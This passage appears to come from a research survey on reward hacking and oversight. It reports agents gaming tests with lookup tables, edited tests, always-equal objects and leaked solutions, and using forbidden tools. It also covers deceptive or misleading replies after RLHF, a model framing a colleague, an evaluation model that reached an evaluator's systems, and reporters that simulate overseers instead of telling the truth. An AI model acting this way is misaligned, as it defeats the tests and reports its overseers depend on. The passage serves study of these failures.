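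*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied the language that such training produces. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top rating, a reported 48% increase. In a marketplace test, all four measured kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and paltering. A check of individual facts would miss paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements.

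Agents that use tools can improve their scores through actions that aren't rated. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer questions by searching for information. The models also had a forbidden tool that gave access to the correct answers. The training reward depended on task success and didn't penalize using the tool. In a separate role-playing test, the agent played a professional with a hidden goal or a concealed mistake. A user asked about it, and a reward model scored the agent's replies.

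| Model | Used the forbidden tool | Answered correctly without it | Role-play reward score | Deceptive role-play replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% → 99.7% | 15.8% → 0.0% | −1.73 → 1.80 | 88.3% → 93.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% → 99.9% | 27.6% → 0.0% | −2.95 → 2.38 | 80.9% → 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% → 100.0% | 33.2% → 0.0% | −4.31 → 3.16 | 69.0% → 30.9% |

Each cell gives the result before and after training. In the search task, all three models stopped succeeding by permitted means. Adding general training on helpfulness and safety still left use of the forbidden tool above 99%. The agents presented the forbidden answers as ordinary search results in only 5% to 15% of cases, so most of this was open rule-breaking that the reward did not penalize. It resembles the failures of automatic graders more than failures caused by a human rater's mistaken belief.

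The role-playing results are less uniform. The reward score rose sharply for every model, but deception rose for one and fell for two. A language model judged which replies were deceptive and agreed with human labels on 93.3% of a sample of 480. Training on a partial view therefore doesn't always make an agent more deceptive. The effect depends on whether the replies that score well happen to be honest.

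### Correcting for what the rater believes

Raters judge what they think the agent did, but ordinary RLHF treats their ratings as judgments of what it actually did. Developers who know what the raters think it did can correct for the difference.

Return to the first installation example, and suppose the agent hid errors in every training run, so the rater never saw a failure openly. The rater valued a visible success at 1 and a blank log at 0.4, measured from skipping at 0. The comparisons alone do not supply that zero point. If developers know that the rater took a blank log to mean success with probability 0.8, they can solve for the value f of a failure:

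0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × f = 0.4, so f = −2

They can then score each hidden failure as −2 instead of 0.4. Attempting the installation is now worth −0.5, so the agent learns to skip it.

The method fails if the rater never sees a success separately from a failure. If every attempt leaves a blank log, the developers know only that 0.8s + 0.2f = 0.4, where s is the value of a success and f is the value of a failure. The true values, s = 1 and f = −2, satisfy this equation, but so do s = 0 and f = 2. An agent trained on the second pair would try to make installations fail. More ratings of blank logs would not help, because each gives the same equation.

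Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It is the set of changes to the return function that average to zero under the rater's belief, whatever the rater observes. Here, raising s by 1 and lowering f by 4 changes the average by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. No learning method can rule out such changes from the ratings alone, although other knowledge about what the user wants might.

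Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with the corrected version in four small installation tasks. The ordinary version never learned the best behavior, while the corrected one did in three tasks. In one of those three, the ratings left some ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the success to luck. In the fourth task, the corrected version still learned to hide errors. A successful installation there looked the same whether or not the agent had used the error-hiding command, so the ratings were consistent with the user liking the command itself.

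### Raters who think in features

This correction requires a probability for every run that might have produced a log. A run can contain thousands of commands, and no rater considers all the possible runs. Lang and Forré instead assume that raters think in terms of a limited number of features, such as whether a program works or whether its code is simple. These features make up the rater's ontology, the set of concepts the rater uses to represent the agent's work.

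Their *human belief model* has three main parts. The features are the first. The second is a function λ that gives the true strength of each feature in a run, and the third is a function ε that gives the strength the rater believes it has after seeing an observation. If R_i is the value the rater places on feature i, then

G(run) = Σ λ_i(run) · R_i

rating(observation) = Σ ε_i(observation) · R_i

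The values R_i are the same in both equations. Developers who know λ and ε can therefore work out R from the ratings and use it to calculate the true return.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a person who rates code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose two samples are both valid code with a vulnerability, and the rater notices the vulnerability in sample A but misses it in sample B. The rater gives A a score of −3 and B a score of 2. The rater sees only validity in B, so validity is worth 2. A is also valid, so its vulnerability must be worth −3 − 2 = −5. The developers can now correct B's score to −3, although the rater never noticed its vulnerability.

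Without sample A, or another in which the rater notices a vulnerability, the ratings are compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. A belief model is *complete* if no such ambiguity about the return remains. It is guaranteed to be complete if the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features that the rater believes are present in the observations. Under this condition, the rater must notice, at least some of the time, any harmful feature that can occur. Raters can miss a flaw repeatedly without making the return ambiguous, provided that the developers know when the raters missed it.

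Knowing something about the rater's values can also remove ambiguity. Lang and Forré describe a simulated hand that presses a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater sees the scene from one side and can't tell the near row from the far row, so the ratings can't rule out a return function that rewards a press in one position and penalizes its mirror image equally. Developers can rule it out and recover the correct return if they assume that the scene's orientation doesn't matter.

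### Covering a belief model that nobody can write down

Developers don't have a list of the features a rater uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model could replace the true belief model. A substitute *covers* the true model if, for any values the rater might place on their own features, some values for the substitute's features produce the same ratings and the same true returns. If the substitute is also complete, any values that reproduce the ratings also give the correct return. A more flexible substitute is more likely to cover the true model, but its ambiguity is at least as large as that of a less flexible one, so it may need more varied ratings.

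A substitute covers the true model if there is a *linear ontology translation* between them, meaning a fixed set of weighted sums that turns the substitute's features into the rater's. The translation must work both for what happened in each run and for what the rater believes after each observation. The developers don't need to find it.

This led Lang and Forré to propose large pretrained models as substitutes. Such a model represents its input internally as a long list of numbers, and these numbers can serve as features. The procedure would be:

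1. Give the model only what the rater saw, and record its internal numbers.
2. Fit a weighted sum of those numbers to the rater's scores.
3. Give the model the complete run, including what the rater did not see, and apply the same weighted sum.
4. Train the agent on the resulting scores.

In the simplest case, the proposal differs from ordinary RLHF only in the reward model's input during training. An ordinary reward model trained on the full run learns to score a hidden error at 0.4, because the rater gave that score. Under the proposal, the reward model is trained on the same blank log the rater saw, so it learns to score blank logs. It gets the hidden error as input only when it scores the agent. To score the error correctly, its internal representation of a blank log would have to reflect the same mixture of likely success and possible failure that the rater had in mind.

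That is plausible when the rater lacks information. It is less plausible when the rater sees everything but doesn't understand it, because a capable model may recognize a vulnerability that the rater overlooked. Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A prompt might change what the model writes without changing what it represents internally, and an early version might overlook different things than a person would.

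Li and colleagues object that earlier methods based on raters' beliefs need developers to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. Using a pretrained model would avoid this manual step, but Lang and Forré support the idea only with a theoretical argument, not experiments. Asking the agent what it did would avoid modeling the rater, but it requires a reliable way to elicit what the agent knows.

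### How realistic are the assumptions?

The proposal depends on weighted sums in two places, but not every concept is a weighted sum of simpler ones. Suppose a program works only if its files are in place and its settings are correct. Neither condition has any value alone, so a weighted sum would have to give each a weight of zero, and the two together would then also get a value of zero. The substitute therefore needs an internal feature for the combination itself. Lang and Forré cite research showing that language models represent many human concepts linearly, but the theory requires an exact translation of every concept that matters to the rater. They assume that a sufficiently capable model would provide one, and they leave nonlinear versions to future work.

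Developers also have to know what the rater observed, which may be less than what was on the screen. Suppose an error message appears on line 900 of a log, and a rater who only skims the log gives it a score of 0.4. If the developers assume that the rater read every line, they will conclude that the rater values a visible failure at 0.4. The correction then does harm because it treats the rater's oversight as a preference. Recording which parts of the log the rater opened would help, although it would not show what the rater understood.

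There is another problem if raters only compare outputs, because comparisons leave an unknown constant in the ratings. This constant is harmless in ordinary RLHF. Here, the fitted weights might account for it with a feature that is equally strong in everything the rater saw but varies between complete runs, and the error would then change which run scores best. Lang and Forré acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold in this case and that only experiments can show how much this matters.

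Finally, the developers must keep their account of the rater's beliefs accurate. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, but even a small error can change the agent's decision. In the installation example, suppose the developers assume that the rater gives a blank log an 80% chance of meaning success, but the true figure has risen to 90%. The rater now scores a blank log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. The developers solve 0.8 + 0.2f = 0.7 and conclude that a failure is worth −0.5 instead of −2. An attempt then appears to be worth 0.25, so the agent learns to attempt installations it should skip.

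The agent itself can cause such a shift. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and exclude agents that tell the rater how their work turned out. The shopping chatbots did that, and customers formed their expectations of a product from the chatbot's claims about it. Developers who measured raters' beliefs once, before training, would miss any change caused by the agent's new claims.

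## What happens when tests or rubrics stand in for the task?

Developers can have a program score the agent's work instead of depending on what a rater believes. For coding tasks, the program is usually a test suite, which runs the agent's code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For work without a single right answer, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for which a person or a language model awards points. A test suite or rubric defines correct behavior only for the inputs or criteria it includes.

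Suppose the company from the migration example wants a function that converts dates with the day first, such as 25/12/1999, into the form 1999-12-25. It supplies two tests:

- 25/12/1999 should become 1999-12-25.
- 03/03/2021 should become 2021-03-03.

The agent writes this:

```
def convert(date):
    month, day, year = date.split("/")
    if int(month) > 12:
        month, day = day, month
    return f"{year}-{month}-{day}"
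```

The function assumes that the month comes first, and swaps the two numbers only if the first is too large to be a month. It passes both tests, but it turns 04/05/2020, which is 4 May, into 5 April. In a non-leap year it gets 132 of the 365 dates wrong, those whose day is 12 or less and differs from the month.

The company wanted D in the equivalence statement to contain every valid date, but its tests cover only two. This function would fail a third test on 04/05/2020. All three tests would still pass a function that looks up the expected answers in a table and returns nothing for any other date. Each added test rules out some wrong programs, but a lookup table can be built to pass any finite list of tests.

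### Why optimization makes the gap worse

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidate programs. Ten are useless programs that pass every test by looking up stored answers. The other 990 are honest attempts, the best of which passes 95% of the tests. Picking a program at random gives the developer a useless one 1% of the time, but picking the program with the highest score always does. Training resembles picking by score because it reinforces whatever scored well.

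*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each task had visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined the same features. On one task, the agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Instead, it worked out the outputs of the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This submission passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the table because its visible score was higher.

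An agent can score better on a proxy, the reward that developers measure, while doing worse on the true reward. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises the average proxy reward lowers the average true reward. They prove that almost no proxy qualifies when agents can choose any mixture of actions. The only exceptions are when one of the rewards is constant or when both rank every policy in the same order.

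The proof relies on average reward being a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the agent takes that action there. Suppose the true reward depends on both passing tests and readable code, while the proxy depends only on passing tests. An agent can then give up a lot of readability to pass one more test, which raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Because this definition makes nearly every proxy hackable, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add a point of comparison. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for the proxy does worse than the base policy:

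J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

The correlation holds for ordinary behavior, but optimization moves the agent away from that behavior. If the hidden tests stand in for the true reward, choosing the table instead of the genuine compiler lowered that reward from 43% to zero.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran early experiments on how answer quality changes as optimization continues. They used one reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate it. For each question, they generated many answers and kept the one that an imitation scored highest. Quality, as scored by the original reward model, roughly followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers were from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. Quality therefore rose until d reached α/(2β) and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising.

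In 2026, Zhao and colleagues found no such regular curve for coding agents. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the worst cases became more severe.

### When features work only separately

Most of the gap in SpecBench did not come from deliberate exploits. In one database task, an agent wrote separate code for selecting, joining and grouping records. Each part worked alone, but the parts did not share the information needed to answer a query that used all three. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

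Such failures tended to be worse on larger tasks. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size was only a rough predictor. Weaker models had larger gaps, although nearly all models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but much of it could equally be incomplete work. A database that handles simple queries is still better than the starter code, so it might not count as hacking under Laidlaw's definition.

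Zhao and colleagues also tried adding visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They suggest that more tests help when the agent can do the work but lacks information about what to build, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

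Researchers can separate cheating from incompetence by using tests that agents can't pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written instructions and told agents that the instructions took priority, so any pass meant that the agent had broken the instructions. When the researchers changed a single expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems.

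The agents used four strategies, which affect different parts of the comparison:

| Strategy | Example | What the agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the tests | Replace the expected answer | The reference |
| Redefine equality | Return an object that counts as equal to anything | The observation function |
| Keep extra records | Return a different answer the second time the test calls the function | The implementation, to fit the tests |
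| Special-case the tests | Recognize a test input and return the expected answer | The implementation, to fit the tests |

A coding agent often has permission to edit the tests that check its work, whereas a circuit cannot change the golden reference model it is checked against. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, this stopped agents from editing them, but other ways of cheating still worked. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero but also reduced the agents' success on ordinary tasks.

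Clearer instructions reduced cheating more in some settings than in others. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a prompt with instructions to stop, explain any flawed test and not tailor its code to pass. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change reduced its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the task by asking for human help then reduced the rate to 9%, though this option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

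Newer models still cheat on these tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cheated on 78–100% of ImpossibleBench tasks, but on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking.

Roth and colleagues also built a test that agents could pass honestly. They added a folder containing the solution and the tests to 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Software recorded whether the agent opened those files, so the result did not depend on a judge. Each model attempted every task under five levels of instruction.

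| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking" | Warned of a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

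Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because developers can ask an agent not to cheat but can't name a loophole they don't know about. Specific prohibitions worked better, but an agent could interpret them literally. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, it ran the solution script and reasoned that running a file might not count as reading it.

The first column probably overstates misconduct. A note in the folder described the files but did not forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to redo the work without it. On the other hand, the software recorded only the planted shortcuts, so agents may have used others.

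How much a model cheats depends on the benchmark, so no single number can describe it. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on all three benchmarks, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench.

### Attacks on the grader

Agents also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol by estimating its time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. Hidden tests therefore protect a task only if the agent can't extract them, and the cheating made the result hard to interpret:

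| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same kind of behavior in exercises where models break into simulated computer systems under set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it analyzed tried to cheat some of the time, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems and triggered a security alert. Asking models about their conduct was not a reliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

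Reviewing the grader can remove some of these opportunities. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a flaw in SWE-bench, whose grader accepted test results from the same environment in which it ran the agent's code, so that code could change the reported results without fixing anything. The developer Poolside reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that agents could find reference solutions for all four agent benchmarks it used, through leaked project histories or web searches. Poolside removed the histories, then checked for cheating with a language-model judge and manual review, and found no significant cheating in its own models' runs.

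Graders that read the agent's work can catch cheating that a test score doesn't show, but they don't catch all of it. In ImpossibleBench, language-model monitors detected 86–89% of cheating attempts on the short problems and 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark of 517 agent runs covering 54 kinds of hack, on which GPT-5.2 detected 63%.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had warned that June that a sharp fall in visible misbehavior would not be entirely reassuring, because models might have learned to avoid detection.

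### Would a maintainer accept the work?

An agent can also pass the tests without cheating and still produce work that nobody wants. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

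The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR used this figure to adjust for inconsistency among reviewers, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure.

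Human developers usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had no chance to do so, and newer models might do better. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The result shows that a test score overstated how much of their work was ready to use.

Tests can also reject valid solutions because developers often write them to confirm one particular change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains. METR checked a small sample of patches that had failed the tests and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution in 1 of 27 issues.

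A rubric can include qualities that are hard to test, such as whether a repair will last. *Incident-Arena* (2026) used rubrics with GPT-6 Astra as the judge to identify agents that deliberately substituted a temporary recovery for a durable fix. If developers trained agents on such a rubric, the agents would learn to satisfy its wording. For example, a criterion that a service must survive a restart would rule out some temporary fixes, but an agent could still meet it with a fix that fails a week later.

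### Does learned cheating spread?

Training on exploitable tasks can teach an agent to cheat, and this may affect its behavior elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes a similar result from Taylor and colleagues, who trained models on harmless hacks in tasks such as poetry and found that some then produced fantasies about establishing dictatorships.

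In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with four open models. They trained the models on programming problems whose graders had known weaknesses. In one version, the prompt described the weaknesses but asked the model not to exploit them. In a second, the models were first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing the hacks. All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most training settings, but only the two Olmo models did so in the second.

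Wider misbehavior was much less consistent. In the most striking result, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on the documents framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but its average rate of misbehavior across all the misalignment tests was 12.8%. The comparison model, trained the same way but with the hacks disabled, also drifted toward misbehavior, so cheating may not explain the whole increase. The larger Olmo model showed a clearer rise over its own comparison model.

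When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompts, misbehavior increased in three models and decreased in GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model. The documents alone increased misbehavior in two models before any training on the coding tasks. Learning to cheat therefore does not reliably make a model misbehave elsewhere, and some of the effect may come from how researchers introduce the hacks.

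## What if the agent uses concepts the overseer does not have?

Ratings, tests and rubrics all depend on someone who can recognize a good result, but an overseer may see everything an agent did and still be unable to judge it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives two examples that help to separate missing information from missing understanding. In one, astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet existed, but nobody identified Neptune as that planet until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. The astronomers knew what they were looking for, and a better instrument supplied the missing information.

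The other example is a drone that steers by a camera and a laser scanner and sends both feeds to its operator. The operator can't interpret the scanner's points, so the drone may estimate an object's shape and distance much better than the operator can, and more scans would not help.

The operator at least has the concepts of shape and distance. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting physical principles that no person understands. An overseer could watch every step and still not be able to say what was wrong. But the overseer may not need to learn the physics, only its consequences in familiar terms, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault.

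### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a building full of locks, sensors and other devices. Its *predictor* uses recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Another model learns from people's ratings which predicted videos look good. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good.

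Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a false image, and the predicted video would still look perfect. Extra cameras might help, but the system would then search for actions that look good on those cameras too.

To predict such footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent that the camera will stop showing the real room. This knowledge is *latent*, meaning it affects the predictor's computation but does not appear in the video. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report it. Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The reporter does the job of a refinement map. A chip designer can look up which register holds an encryption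 key, but nobody has a similar list of where a trained network stores what it knows.

The simplest approach is to train the reporter on situations where people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those situations. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and expresses it in human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

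| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond sits in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in front of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after rigging the camera to show it | No | No | Yes |

The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only when the camera is rigged, and people can't label that case correctly because the camera fools them too. If they label it anyway, the wrong label favors the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the human simulator matches it.

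### Two models of the world

A more formal version compares two world models. The human model has a set S of possible histories, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives what an observer would see in each history. The AI's model has its own histories, probabilities and observation function, written S′, P′ and O′. Both models describe the same observations ω, which here include the video and the actions. A translation c turns each of the AI's histories into a human one. To answer a question q, the reporters compute:

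Direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Suppose the video shows the diamond in place after a strange series of actions. A person sees nothing wrong with the actions and estimates a 99% chance that the diamond is there. The AI's model includes the effect of those actions on the camera, so its estimate is 2%. The direct translator reports that estimate in human terms, while the human simulator ignores it and reasons from the observations as the person would.

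Christiano and colleagues use the term *ontology identification* for finding the right correspondence between the two models. In one of their examples, the predictor represents what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. Translating between the two means searching the points for the diamond and picking the description that matches its location.

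A real translation could be much longer than the human simulator, which is one reason training might not find it. The human simulator needs only P and O, which do not grow when developers build a larger AI, while the translation c may grow with every layer of detail between the AI's concepts and the human ones.

There may also be no single correct translation. Suppose the AI's model tracks individual bacteria, while the human model contains only "sick" and "healthy". If a patient carries unusual bacteria that will do no harm, c must output one of two labels that both fit badly, and either label discards detail. Christiano and colleagues think that people could still judge a predicted future from mundane, unambiguous facts, such as whether the people in it are alive. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are organized in a way that people would not recognize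 and are neither more nor less detailed than human ones.

### Training penalties and their counterexamples

Since both reporters fit the training data, developers could add a penalty that makes the human simulator score worse. Christiano and colleagues examined such ideas on paper. One person would propose a training method, and another would look for a plausible case in which it would produce the wrong reporter. One such case was enough to reject the method, because they wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons. The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, added the idea of penalizing predictable answers in its *ELK prize results*.

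| What developers penalize | Why this should count against the human simulator | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only definitions | In a large enough predictor, the definitions become longer than the model of human reasoning |
| Computation | It reasons from the video afresh, while a translator reuses the predictor's work | If the training questions are easy, its cost stays fixed while the cost of translation grows with the predictor |
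| Use of the predictor's late results | It needs the finished video, while the predictor works out the theft earlier | The predictor may establish that people will be fooled before it establishes whether a theft occurs |
| Compatibility with many predictors | It reads only the video, so it works with almost any predictor | It memorizes its own predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other |
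| Inconsistency between similar cases | It reports tampering only where people could notice it | It learns to pass the consistency checks that people can apply |
| Predictable answers | Its answers ignore facts that people can't see | It uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose a story that fits the video |

In the counterexample about late results, a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe that the diamond is safe, but the predictor has not yet computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either the truth or what people will believe can output "safe" at that point. An honest reporter has to wait for the predictor's result, so it receives a higher penalty.

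These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but they don't measure how often it would. Christiano and colleagues had the most hope for penalties on computation. They could not rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough for direct translation to take less computation than simulating a person. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

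### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues state the problem using *causal influence diagrams*. These are graphs that show how facts about the world affect one another, what an agent observes before it makes a decision, and what determines its reward. Let Y be the fact in question, D the agent's answer, and x everything the agent observes. The answer is *truthful* if D = Y. It is *honest* if no other value is more probable according to the agent's own model A:

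Pr_A(Y = D | x) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y | x), for every possible value y

A football referee who trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time will sometimes give an honest but false answer. Under this definition, an agent whose model gives a 51% chance of sunshine is honest if it says the sun is shining.

Developers usually can't read an agent's beliefs, so they have to reward true answers and hope for honest ones. This works when the observations settle the answer and the agent's model of the world is accurate enough, because the honest answers are then exactly the true ones. Even when the observations don't settle the answer, an agent rewarded for each true answer does best by giving the one it considers most likely. This requires a checker who is always right, although errors the agent can't predict may do no harm.

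However, Friedl and colleagues prove that if the checker makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximizes the reward will give the checker's wrong answer instead of its own best guess. They call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*.

Their main theorem concerns a checker who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. During training, an agent that aims to state the truth and an agent that aims to match the checker give the same answers and get the same reward. A training method that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training may therefore produce an evaluation simulator. The difference appears only when the agent meets a case the checker would get wrong.

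The proof covers only indifferent strategies, meaning those where training could produce either agent as far as the developers know. The abstract describes the result more broadly, as ruling out any strategy that relies on feedback about behavior and is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem would not apply if developers had good reason to think that their training algorithm favors direct translators, even if all the feedback came from behavior. It also would not apply if a penalty or an inspection of the agent's internals reliably excluded evaluation simulators. The theorem does not give a probability of failure, so it is consistent with a method that produces an honest agent 999 times in 1,000.

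The theorem also assumes that the developers and the agent share one set of variables and that each question clearly refers to one of those variables. It therefore shows that honesty is hard to guarantee even when the developers' questions don't need translating into the agent's concepts. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponded to the question.

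### Might training produce an honest reporter anyway?

One reason for optimism is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. A diamond keeps its shape and moves as one piece, so a predictor can save a lot of work by representing it as an object. ELK already assumes some overlap, since asking what the predictor knows about the diamond makes sense only if it knows something about it. Lang and Forré's proposal to use a pretrained model's features in place of a rater's requires a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which a fixed weighted sum translates between the two sets of features.

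However, two learners can track the same thing in very different ways. One system might locate a footballer with a GPS device, and another by reading about his matches and private life. Both could name the right city, but only the first would represent him as moving continuously. A predictor might also compute the motion of atoms without grouping them into a diamond. If the predictor did have the human concepts, a reporter could more easily learn to translate what it represents, but the reporter could still learn to simulate a person instead.

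A reporter could also learn a translation that fits the training answers without using the intended concept. Suppose the trainers supply 20 yes-or-no answers about the diamond, and the predictor has a million unrelated internal signals, each equally likely to be on or off. A signal matches all 20 answers by chance with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so on average about one signal will match. The reporter could use that signal as its translation of "diamond". More answers would eliminate accidental matches, but not a signal for "the video shows a diamond", which matches every answer that people get from the video. Supporters of interpretability research suggest training the reporter on experts' explanations of the predictor's parts, so that its translation has to be consistent with how the predictor works.

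Others expect ordinary training to favor honesty because the predictor has already worked out the truth and networks tend to learn simple solutions first. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's mistakes. A systematic error, such as rewarding agreement with the user, can also be a simple rule that the network learns.

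### Experiments with imperfect supervision

Harris and colleagues tried to make use of a model's ability to imitate evaluators. They described the evaluator in each training prompt, then asked for answers that would satisfy a better evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, a small Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the prompt said the evaluator was. When the researchers described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers. Models trained without these descriptions accepted 47.9%, about the same as before training. The method worked in six of nine runs.

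In the other experiment, a Llama model was trained to write political articles from examples with labeled biases. When asked for unbiased writing, it was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered only part of the even-handedness lost in the biased training. Both experiments used ideas that the model had probably encountered in earlier training, such as addition and political bias. The method might not work if the better evaluator needs a concept that people can't describe.

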